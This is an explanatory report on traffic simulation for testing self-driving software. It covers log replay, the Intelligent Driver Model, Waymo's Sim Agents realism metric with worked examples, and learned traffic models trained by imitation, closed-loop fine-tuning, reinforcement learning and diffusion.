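# Simulated traffic for testing self-driving vehicles: reacting agents, joint rollouts and rare hazards

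## Why a recorded drive cannot test a new driving system

Traffic simulation tests self-driving software on a modelled road, among simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians, before the software drives on a real one. Developers rely on it because road tests are slow and expensive, and because two versions of the software can never meet exactly the same situation on the road, as *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) points out. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, automatically simulates millions of miles with new release candidates, according to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022).

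Most of these simulations start from a recording. A car with cameras and laser scanners drives through a city, and labelling software works out where every nearby road user was at each moment. Much of the research uses two public collections. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), which Waymo introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), holds about 103,000 twenty-second scenes, selected for interaction between road users. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a collection from the company Motional that includes a simulator and 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

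In this report, the tested vehicle is the one whose software is being evaluated (papers call it "ego", "AV" or "ADV"). Its planner is the software that chooses its motion. A simulated agent is any other road user that the simulator moves, and the traffic model is whatever moves all of them. A rollout is one simulated future of a scene, from a recorded start to a fixed end. With WOMD, a rollout usually gets one second of recorded history and runs for eight seconds.

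### A merge, one second late

Suppose a recording shows the tested vehicle joining a motorway from a slip road. Every vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h, about 22 metres a second. The tested vehicle enters the lane 32 metres ahead of car B, and B holds its speed without incident.

A developer now runs the same scene with a new planner. The new planner drives a little more cautiously on the slip road, so the tested vehicle enters the lane at the same spot and speed, but one second later. B has come 22 metres closer in that second, and the gap is now 10 metres. That is tight but common in everyday driving, and a human in B would probably lift off the accelerator. The tested vehicle then slows to 70 km/h to leave room for a lorry ahead. But the simulator repeats B's recorded motion, at a steady 80 km/h. B closes the 10 metres in a little under four seconds and drives through the tested vehicle,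 and the simulator counts a collision.

The run cannot show whether that was the planner's fault. B was recorded driving behind a car 32 metres ahead, so we don't know how it would have responded to one only ten metres ahead.

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) uses the term pose divergence for the gap in position, heading, speed and acceleration between what the tested vehicle does in simulation and what it did in the log. In the merge, the gap in position is 22 metres as soon as the new planner is a second behind, and it grows once the tested vehicle slows down. Bergamini and colleagues, who call the same thing simulation drift, note that even slight braking can be enough for the car behind to run into the tested vehicle.

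In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a planner to generate drives that departed from nuPlan recordings. They filtered these by rule and by hand, keeping those that put pressure on the surrounding cars but left them a reasonable way to respond. When the surrounding cars repeated their recorded motion, at least one hit the tested vehicle in 83.46% of the 2,636 scenes. Because the team picked scenes for conflict, this is not a false-collision rate for ordinary testing, but it does apply to the kind of scene that testers most want to run. In 937 of the scenes, the tested vehicle kept roughly to its recorded path and changed only its timing, as in the merge.

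### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test avoids the problem by never letting the planner's choices take effect. The planner receives the recorded scene and proposes a trajectory, and the tester measures how far that trajectory is from the one the human driver took. The vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the planner proposes, so there are no false collisions, but the tester cannot learn where the planner's choices would have led.

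The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" also apply to models that generate motion. A model works in open loop if it produces a whole future at once, without observing what happens on the way. In closed loop, every participant observes the updated scene at each step and acts on it. In the merge, with steps of a tenth of a second, the tested vehicle crosses the line, B's model detects a car ten metres ahead and slows B slightly, the planner detects that B has slowed, and so on until the rollout ends.

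Good open-loop results are a poor guide to closed-loop driving. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, a planner that learned by imitating human drivers, with a simple rule-based planner that follows the lane and keeps its distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop and the rule-based planner scored 0.30. In closed loop among replayed cars, UrbanDriver scored 0.68 and the rule-based planner 0.73. The open-loop test measures closeness to the human trajectory, while the closed-loop test measures safety, progress and comfort, so UrbanDriver's drop from 0.90 to 0.68 means little by itself. The change in ranking is more informative. In closed loop, a planner's small errors affect where the car goes next and can lead it into situations that were not in the planner's training data.

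So the tested vehicle has to be free to deviate from the recorded drive, and something other than the recording has to determine how B responds.

### Log replay and the Intelligent Driver Model

Two older methods of moving the surrounding traffic are still widely used. The first is log replay, the method applied to B above. It needs no model of human behaviour, and it reproduces real traffic almost perfectly as long as the tested vehicle repeats the recorded drive. However, a closed-loop test with replayed traffic is only half closed, because B does not respond to the planner. Once the tested vehicle departs from the recorded drive, the replayed agents look reckless because they never brake, wait or make room for it as real drivers do. Montali and colleagues therefore conclude that they "heavily overestimate the aggressiveness of real actors". The first paper on nuPlan, *NuPlan* (2021), cites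 earlier work in which non-reacting traffic caused the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation, for instance by running into the tested vehicle.

The second method is a formula. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing devised the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) for *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, a study of jams on German motorways that appeared in 2000. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car ahead, and the speed Δ*v* at which it is closing that gap:

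$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here *a* is the car's maximum acceleration and *v*₀ is the driver's desired speed. The first two terms in the bracket describe driving on an empty road, where the car accelerates hard from rest and stops accelerating at *v*₀. The last term represents braking, based on how the actual gap compares with a desired gap *s*\*. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance *s*₀, the distance the car covers in a chosen time *T*, and an extra amount when the car is approaching the one ahead. The constant *b* is a comfortable rate of braking.

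Now put B under IDM at the moment of the late merge, with *v* = 22.2 m/s, a gap of 10 metres and no difference in speed. Typical values for a car are *v*₀ = 120 km/h, *T* = 1.5 s, *s*₀ = 2 m and *a* = 1.4 m/s². The desired gap is then 2 + 22.2 × 1.5 = 35.3 metres, and

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 1.4\,\left[\,1 - 0.20 - (35.3/10)^2\,\right] \approx -16.4\ \text{m/s}^2$$

No ordinary car can brake like that. At the recorded gap of 32 metres, the same formula gives a gentle −0.6 m/s².

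The numbers for the late merge come from Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), two of whom helped invent IDM. In *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, they simulated a car cutting in at 80 km/h with a ten-metre gap. The IDM car behind it braked at 8 m/s², which they took as the physical limit. They consider the situation only mildly critical, and their modified model never brakes at more than 2 m/s² in it. IDM brakes harder because it keeps enough room to stop even if the car in front suddenly brakes to a standstill, whereas human drivers mostly trust that it won't.

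Montali and colleagues describe IDM agents as "overly accommodating and reactive", and the calculation supports this description for the moments after the merge. An aggressive planner can force its way into a ten-metre gap and B will brake as hard as physics allows, so the simulator counts no collision. The description fits less well before the merge, because IDM reacts only to the car ahead, which is a different car while the tested vehicle is still on the slip road. B does not slow down or change lanes to let the tested vehicle in. *nuPlan-R* (2025) attributes similar failures around stationary vehicles to IDM's "purely longitudinal dynamics".

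Simulators differ in how they fit the formula to a real road. In nuPlan, IDM cars follow the centre line of their lane. In Waymax (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), they follow their recorded path and change only their speed. Neither method covers everyone on the street. In nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues apply IDM only to vehicles and replay the recorded movements of pedestrians and cyclists, whose behaviour they consider "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". So even in nuPlan's "reactive" mode, a pedestrian steps off the kerb at the recorded time, even if a vehicle is now there.

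Popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically still use simple rules or replay, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds simulations of road works from dashcam videos, takes its reacting traffic from nuPlan's rule-based IDM agents. The choice between the two methods affects test scores. On nuPlan, the recorded human drive itself scores 93.5 out of 100 among replayed cars and 80.3 among IDM cars, according to *CaRL* (2025).

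### Why the simulation uses boxes

In most of this research, the simulator represents each road user, including B, as a box with a position, a heading and a speed, and moves the boxes over a map. In Waymax, a collision occurs when two boxes overlap as seen from above. There are no camera images or laser returns.

Representing traffic as boxes suits many self-driving systems, in which a perception system turns sensor data into a list of objects and the planner works from that list. Bergamini and colleagues chose their simulated state to match the perception system's output exactly, so that they could feed it directly to the planner. Boxes also take far less computation than images, which is the reason Montali and colleagues give for using them. Fu and colleagues add that modelling a driving policy is mainly a problem of behaviour rather than perception.

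However, a simulation of boxes cannot show that the cameras would have missed B in low sun. It also cannot test a system that steers directly from images unless something renders those images. *SimScale* (2025), for example, generates a synthetic front view for each simulated scene. Adding images does not change the problem of how B should respond to a late merge.

### Marginal, joint and conditional distributions

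Real drivers do not all respond alike, so a traffic model has to represent a range of futures and their probabilities. There are several ways to express these probabilities, and the simplest case has two cars with two options each. In a large set of recordings of the same merge, for example, the tested vehicle might go first and B yield in half of them, with the reverse in the other half.

| | B goes | B yields | Total |
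|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested vehicle goes** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Tested vehicle yields** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

*JFP* (2022) uses much the same example, in which two cars at an intersection can each go straight or turn left, but only two of the four combinations are feasible.

The four inner cells are the joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of futures. The totals are the marginal distributions. B's marginal, in the bottom row, is 0.5 for going and 0.5 for yielding, without regard to what the tested vehicle does. A conditional distribution fixes one car's future and gives the probabilities for the other. If the tested vehicle goes, only the first row remains, and dividing it by its total gives B a probability of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 of yielding. *ScePT* (2022) defines conditioning in the same way for whole trajectories, with any number of road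 users fixed. The three are connected by a rule that holds for any two road users, here A and B:

$$p(A, B) = p(A)\; p(B \mid A)$$

Real models predict trajectories rather than one of two options, so their forecasts no longer fit in four cells, but the same definitions apply. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) describes marginal prediction as forecasting each road user's future independently, and joint prediction as modelling all the trajectories together. A marginal forecast for B can still depend on the map and on where all the road users have been so far, as *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains. It does not take into account which future the others go on to take.

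### What the traffic is for

How B should react depends on the purpose of the simulation. One view, used in Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge, is that simulated traffic should reproduce human driving, with each kind of behaviour as frequent as it is on real roads. Another is that it should expose the situations in which the planner fails, however rare they are. A third is that it should help estimate how often the vehicle would crash in service. Whatever the purpose, researchers also disagree about whether simulated drivers should learn by imitating recorded drivers or by practising in the simulator until they reach their destinations without crashing, as in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025).

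## The view that simulated traffic should reproduce human driving

A developer who tests a planner in simulation usually gets a count, such as collisions in 10,000 runs. On one view, the developer can learn about real roads from that count only if simulated road users do what real ones would do, and as often. Montali and colleagues built the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) on this view. They want simulation to support safety validation by Monte Carlo trials, in which a tester runs a planner through many randomly drawn futures and counts how many go wrong. They call simulated agents realistic if the agents match the distribution of scenarios in real driving.

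The late merge shows why the distribution matters. Suppose that, of every 100 human drivers in B's place, 98 would slow down in time and two would be looking at their phones. On the road, the planner's late merge would cause two collisions in every 100 merges. Log replay would give 100 collisions and IDM none. Both figures mostly reflect the traffic model. To get the right figure, a developer needs simulated traffic in which B fails to react in about two of every 100 runs.

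The argument can be put more exactly. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of a scene *s* on the road with the new planner driving, and *q*(*s*) its probability in the simulator. Let *f*(*s*) be 1 if the scene counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. The two failure rates are

$$\text{road: } \sum_s p(s)\,f(s) \qquad\qquad \text{simulator: } \sum_s q(s)\,f(s)$$

These agree for every definition of failure only if *q* = *p*. For a developer who cares about a single kind of failure, a weaker match between *q* and *p* is enough, but many developers use simulators to test for many kinds of failure.

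On this view, some simulated drivers should drive badly. Several entrants in the 2023 challenge designed their models to avoid collisions. One, Collision Avoidance Detour, drew a new future whenever the first draw contained a crash. Montali and colleagues object that real traffic includes distracted drivers and close calls, so such designs leave out some of the rare events in real driving. They can also remove crashes that the tested vehicle caused, which makes its planner look safer than it is.

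### The task

Each WOSAC scene starts with about one second of recorded history, a map and the state of the traffic lights. The entrant's model then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, at ten steps a second, for up to 128 road users including the tested vehicle. The scenes are nine-second windows, some overlapping, cut from the twenty-second WOMD recordings, with about 487,000 for training, 44,000 for validation and 45,000 for the final test. Waymo keeps the recorded futures of the test scenes hidden.

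The model has to move every car, cyclist and pedestrian present when the simulation takes over from the recording. The simulation leaves out anyone who would appear later, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. Montali and colleagues chose this simplification deliberately, and they acknowledge that a planner has to be careful about places from which someone might emerge.

Entrants run their own models and upload the trajectories, about 1.4 million rollouts for the test set. The rules require them to use the updated scene at every step and to move the tested vehicle and the traffic with separate models, so that another planner could replace the vehicle's model. Waymo's team checked compliance in 2023 by reading the entrants' reports, and some entries did not comply. For example, MTR+++, the best entry from outside the winning team, re-planned only every two seconds.

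### Likelihood as a measure of realism

A simulator can generate many futures for a scene, but only one real future is recorded. WOSAC therefore cannot compare the simulated and real distributions by drawing many samples from each, so it measures how probable the recorded future was under the simulator's distribution.

Likelihood suits this purpose because, over many scenes, a model scores highest when its probabilities match how often drivers take each action. If 70% of drivers in some situation yield and 30% go first, a model that gives yielding a probability of 0.7 assigns the recorded outcomes a geometric mean probability of 0.7^0.7 × 0.3^0.3 = 0.54. A model that puts yielding at 0.5 gets 0.50, and an overconfident one that puts it at 0.9 gets 0.47.

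Simpler measures have known defects. A collision rate falls to zero if all the cars stay parked. Average distance from the recorded path penalises a simulated driver who makes a different but equally sensible choice. Montali and colleagues also tried comparing statistics across a whole dataset and found that this was not very sensitive.

Two obstacles stand in the way of computing the likelihood directly. A full scene has up to 128 road users, 80 steps and four numbers per box, or about 41,000 numbers, and no practical set of samples can cover a space that large. Many models can also produce samples without being able to give the probability of a particular future. WOSAC gets round both problems by reducing each rollout to a few features and building a histogram of each. The current features, as Waymo lists them, are:

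- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning rate and change in turning rate.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest road user, whether the agent collides, and the time until it would hit the vehicle ahead if both kept their speed.
- **Map:** distance to the road edge, whether the agent leaves the road, and whether it runs a red light.

The 2023 version had nine of these ten features. The 2025 version added red lights and measured time to collision only for vehicles. The current code also uses smoother estimates of speed and acceleration and checks for collisions between capsules rather than boxes, because rounded ends fit real vehicles better.

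### One feature by hand

*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) gives the full calculation. For one road user and one feature, it pools the values from all steps of all rollouts and sorts them into bins. Each bin's probability is the share of values it contains. The recorded value at each step gets the probability of its bin, and the score is the geometric mean of those probabilities.

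The table below uses a merge in which the recorded B slowed down, with five steps instead of 80 and four rollouts instead of 32. B's recorded speeds were 22.5, 21.5, 20.5, 19.5 and 19.0 m/s. In the four rollouts, B brakes one step later than recorded, harder, more gently, or not at all. The third column counts the 20 resulting simulated speeds. The last two columns show the results if all four rollouts are copies of a single future.

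| Speed (m/s) | Recorded steps | Four varied rollouts | Four copies, no braking | Four copies of the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 4 |
| 20–22 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| 18–20 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 16–18 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Likelihood** | | **0.26** | **0.01** | **0.35** |

Montali and colleagues add 0.1 to every bin, since a single empty bin would otherwise reduce the whole product to zero. For the varied rollouts, the top bin's probability is then 9.1 / 20.4 = 0.446, and the next two are 0.348 and 0.152. The recording has one step in the first of these bins and two in each of the others:

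$$\left(0.446 \times 0.348^2 \times 0.152^2\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.26$$

Collisions and departures from the road are simpler to score. Each is a yes-or-no result per road user in each rollout, so the likelihood is essentially the share of rollouts that agree with the recording.

The scene's realism score is a weighted average over the features, and the published score is the average over all scenes. In 2023, collisions and leaving the road each counted twice as much as any other feature. Averaging likelihoods across scenes, instead of their logarithms, weakens the guarantee that the model with the most accurate probabilities scores best.

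### Why the recording does not score 1

In the example, four perfect copies of the recording score only 0.35. B drove at several different speeds, and a single histogram covers all five steps, so no bin can have a probability of 1. A separate histogram for each step would give the copies a score close to 1, but a simulated driver would then have to brake at exactly the recorded moment to score well, which Montali and colleagues did not want. With the pooled histogram, four copies of the rollout in which B brakes one step late still score 0.30.

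In the real benchmark, 32 copies of the recording scored 0.722 under the 2023 metrics. They scored 1.000 for collisions and for staying on the road, but only 0.330 for acceleration, which varies a lot from step to step. Montali and colleagues treat 0.722 as a practical upper bound, because reaching it requires access to the hidden recordings. A simulator that matched human driving exactly would probably score somewhat less, because its 32 rollouts would vary across the things a driver might have done, and the recording shows only one of them. The gap between a model's score and 0.722 therefore probably overstates how far the model is from being realistic, though nobody knows by how much.

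### The 2023 results

Ten teams submitted 24 test entries between March and May 2023. MVTE won. Its team adapted a motion-prediction model to plan one second ahead, carry out the first tenth of a second and plan again. For each rollout, MVTE chose at random among three trained versions of the model to add variety. The table also includes Wayformer, an existing motion-prediction model that Montali and colleagues turned into a baseline. The last column gives the average distance between simulated and recorded positions.

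| Method | Realism score | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.155 | 50.7 |
| Constant velocity | 0.287 | 7.9 |
| Wayformer, 32 copies of the likeliest future, 10 plans a second | 0.338 | 6.8 |
| Wayformer, 32 varied samples, 10 plans a second | 0.421 | 6.9 |
| Wayformer, 32 copies of the likeliest future, 2 plans a second | 0.575 | 2.5 |
| MVTE | 0.645 | 3.9 |
| The recording itself | 0.722 | 0 |

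These are corrected figures. The competition was decided on an earlier set, which is preserved on Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* page. In December 2023, Waymo improved how it computed collisions and departures from the road.

The score ranks the methods in a sensible order, which is some evidence that it measures what it should. Ranking them by distance from the recorded paths gives a different order. For example, Wayformer with two plans a second stayed closer to those paths than MVTE did, but MVTE scored higher. This would be expected if MVTE's agents often did something reasonable that the recorded drivers did not do.

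On time to collision, even random positions scored 0.734, against 0.881 for the recording, so this feature hardly separates good models from bad. MVTE, the best model of 2023, reproduced the way road users turn better than their speed or the way they keep clear of each other. It almost matched the recording on changes in turning rate (0.481 against 0.489), but was further behind on speed (0.445 against 0.561), acceleration (0.222 against 0.330), distance to the nearest road user (0.383 against 0.485) and collisions (0.893 against 1.000).

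### Varied samples against identical ones

The two Wayformer rows with ten plans a second differ only in how the team chose among the model's predictions. Wayformer predicts several trajectories for each road user and gives each a probability. In the first version, the agents always took the most likely trajectory, and the team submitted the resulting future 32 times. In the second, the team sampled trajectories according to their probabilities, so the 32 futures differed. The second version scored 0.421 and the first 0.338, although the sampled futures were on average no closer to the recording.

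The small histogram shows how this can happen. If all the rollouts keep B at a steady speed but the real B braked, nearly every recorded step lands in an empty bin, and the score drops to 0.01. A model that spreads its rollouts over several plausible reactions is rarely that wrong. The largest gain in the Wayformer comparison was for collisions, from 0.449 to 0.635, but the published figures don't separate the effect of variety from that of safer motion. Planning twice a second instead of ten times affected the overall score more than variety did, raising the identical version to 0.575.

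The variety that improves a score here is ordinary, such as braking early or late, or turning left or going straight. Suppose real drivers do something once in 10,000 such situations. A perfect simulator would show it in about one of every 312 sets of 32 rollouts, and a model that never showed it would score almost as well.

### Scores since 2025

Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open, according to its *Challenges* page. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, report that under the 2025 metrics, constant velocity scores 0.3985 and the recording itself scores 0.8330. The best learned models have nearly equal scores. SMART-R1, the model presented in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), took first place on the leaderboard with 0.7858. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and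 Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, then reported 0.7865 for a model that also uses laser-scanner data and listed a rival, DecompGAIL, at 0.7864.

Ahmadi and colleagues report a higher score for their own model, 0.7867, but it is not comparable. They assumed a perfect red-light score for every model in their table so that they could include entries from before 2025, which had no such score. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues list Ahmadi and colleagues' model at 0.7857. AutoWorld therefore has the highest comparable score in these papers, but its lead over DecompGAIL is hardly meaningful. Ahmadi and colleagues put the standard error of their validation scores at about 0.0003, three times that lead.

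Scores from different years use different metrics, and comparing them directly exaggerates the progress. The top score rose from 0.645 in 2023 to 0.7865, but roughly 0.10 of that 0.14 rise is due to the change of metrics. Ahmadi and colleagues recalculated MVTE's 2023 result with the 2025 weights and got 0.7469. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) uses the 2024 metrics, which are different again. It gives 0.7511 for SMART, the learned model on which SMART-R1 is based, and 0.653 for SUMO, a rule-based simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. A slightly smaller version of SMART gets 0.7814 under the 2025 metrics. *TerraZero* (2026) keeps its 2023 and 2024 results in separate tables for this or a similar reason.

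Ahmadi and colleagues suspect that scores are levelling off partly because the metric has shortcomings, and Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* also examines what it misses. But even if the scores are taken at face value, the models are not yet as realistic as the argument for realism requires. SMART-R1's likelihood for collisions is 0.9709. Since recorded road users almost never collide, this means that a simulated one collides in roughly 3% of eight-second rollouts, or about once every four and a half minutes. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, measured a collision rate of 4.7% for CAT-K, another strong model. Human drivers crash far less often, so many of the collisions a developer counts in such traffic are still caused by the traffic model itself.

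## Training simulated drivers by imitation or by practice

Most of the top models on the WOSAC leaderboard learned to drive by imitation. Their developers trained them on hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes to predict what every road user would do next. Other researchers think simulated drivers should learn mainly by practice, driving among copies of themselves and earning a reward for arriving without a crash, with recordings of people used only to keep the driving style human. Models trained by imitation move much as people do but collide too often, while agents trained only by practice coordinate well with each other but drive in ways that people don't.

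### Traffic as a sequence of tokens

The most successful simulated drivers trained by imitation use a design taken from language models. A language model picks the next token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary, given the text so far. A next-token traffic model does the same with movements. SMART, one such model, has a vocabulary of 2,048 movement tokens, as described in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024). Each token is a half-second piece of trajectory, taken from clusters of recorded movements. One might mean going straight on for 11 metres, and another slowing a little while bearing left. A second vocabulary, of 1,024 short pieces of line, describes the map.

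A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, then assigns each token a probability for each road user, based on that road user's own past, the map and the other road users. For B in the late merge, it might assign 0.5 to a token that slows B slightly and 0.3 to one that keeps B at the same speed, with the rest spread over other movements. The simulator draws one token per road user, moves everyone for half a second, adds the new positions to the history and repeats. An eight-second rollout takes 16 rounds.

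Within a round, the draws are independent:

$$\pi(c_t \mid h_t, M) = \prod_{i} \pi(c_t^i \mid h_t, M)$$

Here *c*ₜⁱ is the token for road user *i*, *h*ₜ is the history that all of them share, and *M* is the map. Two cars can therefore start towards the same gap in the same half-second, but the history in the next round includes both moves, so each car can then give way.

A vocabulary of movement tokens also lets a model represent a choice between different actions. If half the drivers at a junction turn left and half turn right, a model that outputs one position and is trained to minimise its average error will head for the kerb in between, whereas a model that assigns probabilities to tokens can put half on each turn. The second model is trained as a classifier. For each half-second of recorded driving, training finds the token closest to the real movement and makes that token more likely.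 Researchers call this behaviour cloning.

### Why small errors grow

During training by behaviour cloning, the model always predicts from recorded history. Even if a prediction is slightly wrong, the next training example still starts from where the real car was. In simulation, the model's output becomes its next input. If a simulated car drifts 40 centimetres towards the kerb, where few recorded drivers have been, the training data contains few examples of how to get back, and the next prediction is likely to be worse. This difference between the states a model was trained on and those its own actions lead to is called distribution shift, or covariate shift in many papers.

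Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake at each of the 80 steps in a rollout. If the car always recovers at once, it spends 0.08 steps in error on average. If it never recovers, a mistake at step 10 spoils the next 70 steps as well, and the average rises to about 3.2 steps. In general, for a small error rate ε and *T* steps, the average is ε*T* with immediate recovery and about ε*T*²/2 with no recovery. Without recovery, doubling the length of the rollout therefore roughly quadruples the average number of steps in error.

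Wayformer's 2023 scores show how strong the effect can be in a model that learned in open loop. It scored 0.575 with two plans a second and 0.338 with ten. Each new plan starts from the model's own output, and at ten plans a second this happens 80 times in a rollout instead of 16. The score fell even though more frequent observation ought to help a driver. The likelihood score for staying on the road fell from 0.866 to 0.305, and the one for collisions from 0.870 to 0.449. Montali and colleagues tried re-planning intervals from 0.1 to 1.1 seconds and found that realism declined smoothly as the agents re-planned more often.

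Re-planning less often is therefore an easy way to raise the score, and the 2023 entrants who had trained in open loop needed it to do well, but it makes the simulated drivers slower to react. At 80 km/h, B travels 11 metres in half a second, which is more than the gap in the late merge. Human drivers also need time to react, so a delay of this length is not unrealistic in itself, but here it is a by-product of the model's design. The realism score probably penalises the delay very little, because in WOSAC the entrant's own model also drives the tested vehicle. SMART still re-plans only twice a second, although WOSAC's rules require ten times.

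### Training on the model's own mistakes

A more thorough remedy is to let the model drive during training, so that it also trains on the states its errors lead to. Wang, Zhao and Yi (2023), that year's winners, did this in *Multiverse Transformer*. Their model advanced the scene a tenth of a second at a time, and they compared each step with the recording. It was the only entry that year with closed-loop training, and it could re-plan ten times a second without the collapse that Wayformer suffered. The team found that random draws could still lead to unrealistic motion or drift, so their model makes them only at intervals.

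Closed-loop training needs a correct action for states that no recorded driver was in, and people can't label millions of simulated situations by hand. One option is to teach the model to return to the recorded path, but this works only while the simulated car is close to that path. If the recorded car turned left at a junction and the simulated one goes straight on, they are several metres apart a second later, and the "correct" token would make the simulated car swerve across the junction.

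Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a method called CAT-K, short for "closest among top K". It starts with a model that has already been through behaviour cloning and works as follows:

1. Take a recorded scene and, for each road user, find the *K* tokens to which the model gives the highest probability.
2. Of these, carry out the one that ends closest to where the road user really was half a second later.
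3. Store as the training target the token, out of all 2,048, that would have ended closest.
4. Repeat from the new position until the end of the scene, then adjust the model to make the stored targets more likely.

At the junction, the three most likely tokens might be straight on, a wide left turn and a right turn. With *K* = 3, the simulated car takes the wide left turn, which puts it slightly off the recorded path, and the next target trains it to tighten the turn. The car makes the model's typical errors but stays on the recorded route. With *K* = 1, it would always follow the most likely token, even off that route. With *K* = 2,048, it would follow the recording as closely as the vocabulary allows, which is ordinary behaviour cloning.

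The team compared several kinds of further training, all starting from the same model, on 880 validation scenes:

| Further training | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| More behaviour cloning | 0.7590 |
| Recorded paths with random noise added | 0.7562 |
| The model's own rollouts, always the likeliest token | 0.6361 |
| The model's own rollouts, drawn from the five likeliest tokens | 0.6478 |
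| CAT-K, *K* = 5 | 0.7423 |
| CAT-K, *K* = 32 | 0.7616 |
| CAT-K, *K* = 64 | 0.7602 |

Unrestricted rollouts did a lot of harm, as the junction example suggests. Random noise did not help either, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because it puts cars where the model's own errors would rarely take them.

On the 2024 leaderboard, CAT-K raised the score of a SMART model with 7 million parameters from 0.7591 to 0.7702, well above the 0.7614 of a version with 102 million parameters. Behaviour cloning alone reached 0.7671 with better settings, so closed-loop training with CAT-K accounts for 0.0031 of the gain. CAT-K made a clearer difference to a planner for a single car, reducing its collision rate from 5.7% to 4.2%.

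### Rewarding a model for realism

CAT-K still scores a model one half-second at a time, but a collision results from many tokens chosen for at least two road users, and each token may look fine on its own. Reinforcement learning can handle such outcomes. The model acts, a formula converts the result into a reward, and training makes the choices that led to a high reward more likely.

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* uses the WOSAC realism score itself as the reward. In each training scene, the model drives everyone for the full rollout and gets a score *r*. The team then subtracts 0.77, which is about the model's average score:

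$$A = r - 0.77$$

If *A* is positive, training makes the tokens in that rollout more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The quantity that training minimises also contains a penalty for change:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\bar{\pi}_\theta}\,A \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model gives to the chosen token, and the barred version is the same number treated as a constant, so only the numerator changes in training. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, which is the model as it was at the start of this stage. The weight β is 0.04. With a weight ten times smaller, the model moved too far from what it had learned from recordings, and with one ten times larger, the reward had too little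 effect. The full recipe includes a round of CAT-K before the reward stage and another after it, because reinforcement learning can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier.

The resulting model, SMART-R1, scored 0.7858 on the test scenes, against 0.7846 for CAT-K alone. In a smaller trial on 2% of the validation scenes, the score was 0.7734 after one round of CAT-K, 0.7740 after the reward stage and 0.7746 after the final round. Gains of 0.0006 on so few scenes could be chance. Three standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO, DPO and GRPO, lowered the score to 0.7611, 0.7682 and 0.7701 respectively.

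Training a model on the score that will rank it is also somewhat circular, because the model may get better at whatever the score measures without becoming more realistic in other ways. Even on collisions, where the reward stage should have had an advantage, the likelihood rose only from 0.9702 to 0.9709.

### Diffusion models and how they re-plan

A diffusion model generates the futures of all road users together, by removing noise. The same technique is behind many image generators. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *SceneDiffuser*, store a scene as an array with an entry for each road user, time step and feature, such as position or heading. During training, they mix a recorded array *x* with random noise ε:

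$$z = \cos\left(\tfrac{\pi t}{2}\right) x + \sin\left(\tfrac{\pi t}{2}\right) \varepsilon$$

Training mixes the recording with noise, from none at *t* = 0 to only noise at *t* = 1, and a neural network learns to recover the recording from the mixture. To generate a new future, the simulator keeps the past and the map fixed, fills the future with noise, and passes the result through the network 16 times, with less noise each time. The network generates all the drivers' futures together, so it can fit them to one another. A tester can also fix other values, such as a car's position after three seconds, and have the network fill in the rest.

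The result is an open-loop future, in which no one can react to a new planner. One solution is to generate a new future at every step and carry out only its first tenth of a second. Simulating eight seconds this way takes 1,280 passes through the network instead of 16, and Jiang and colleagues found that it lowered realism from 0.730 to 0.492. They attribute the drop to inconsistent plans. Each future starts from new noise, so a car may begin to change lanes under one plan and abandon it under the next.

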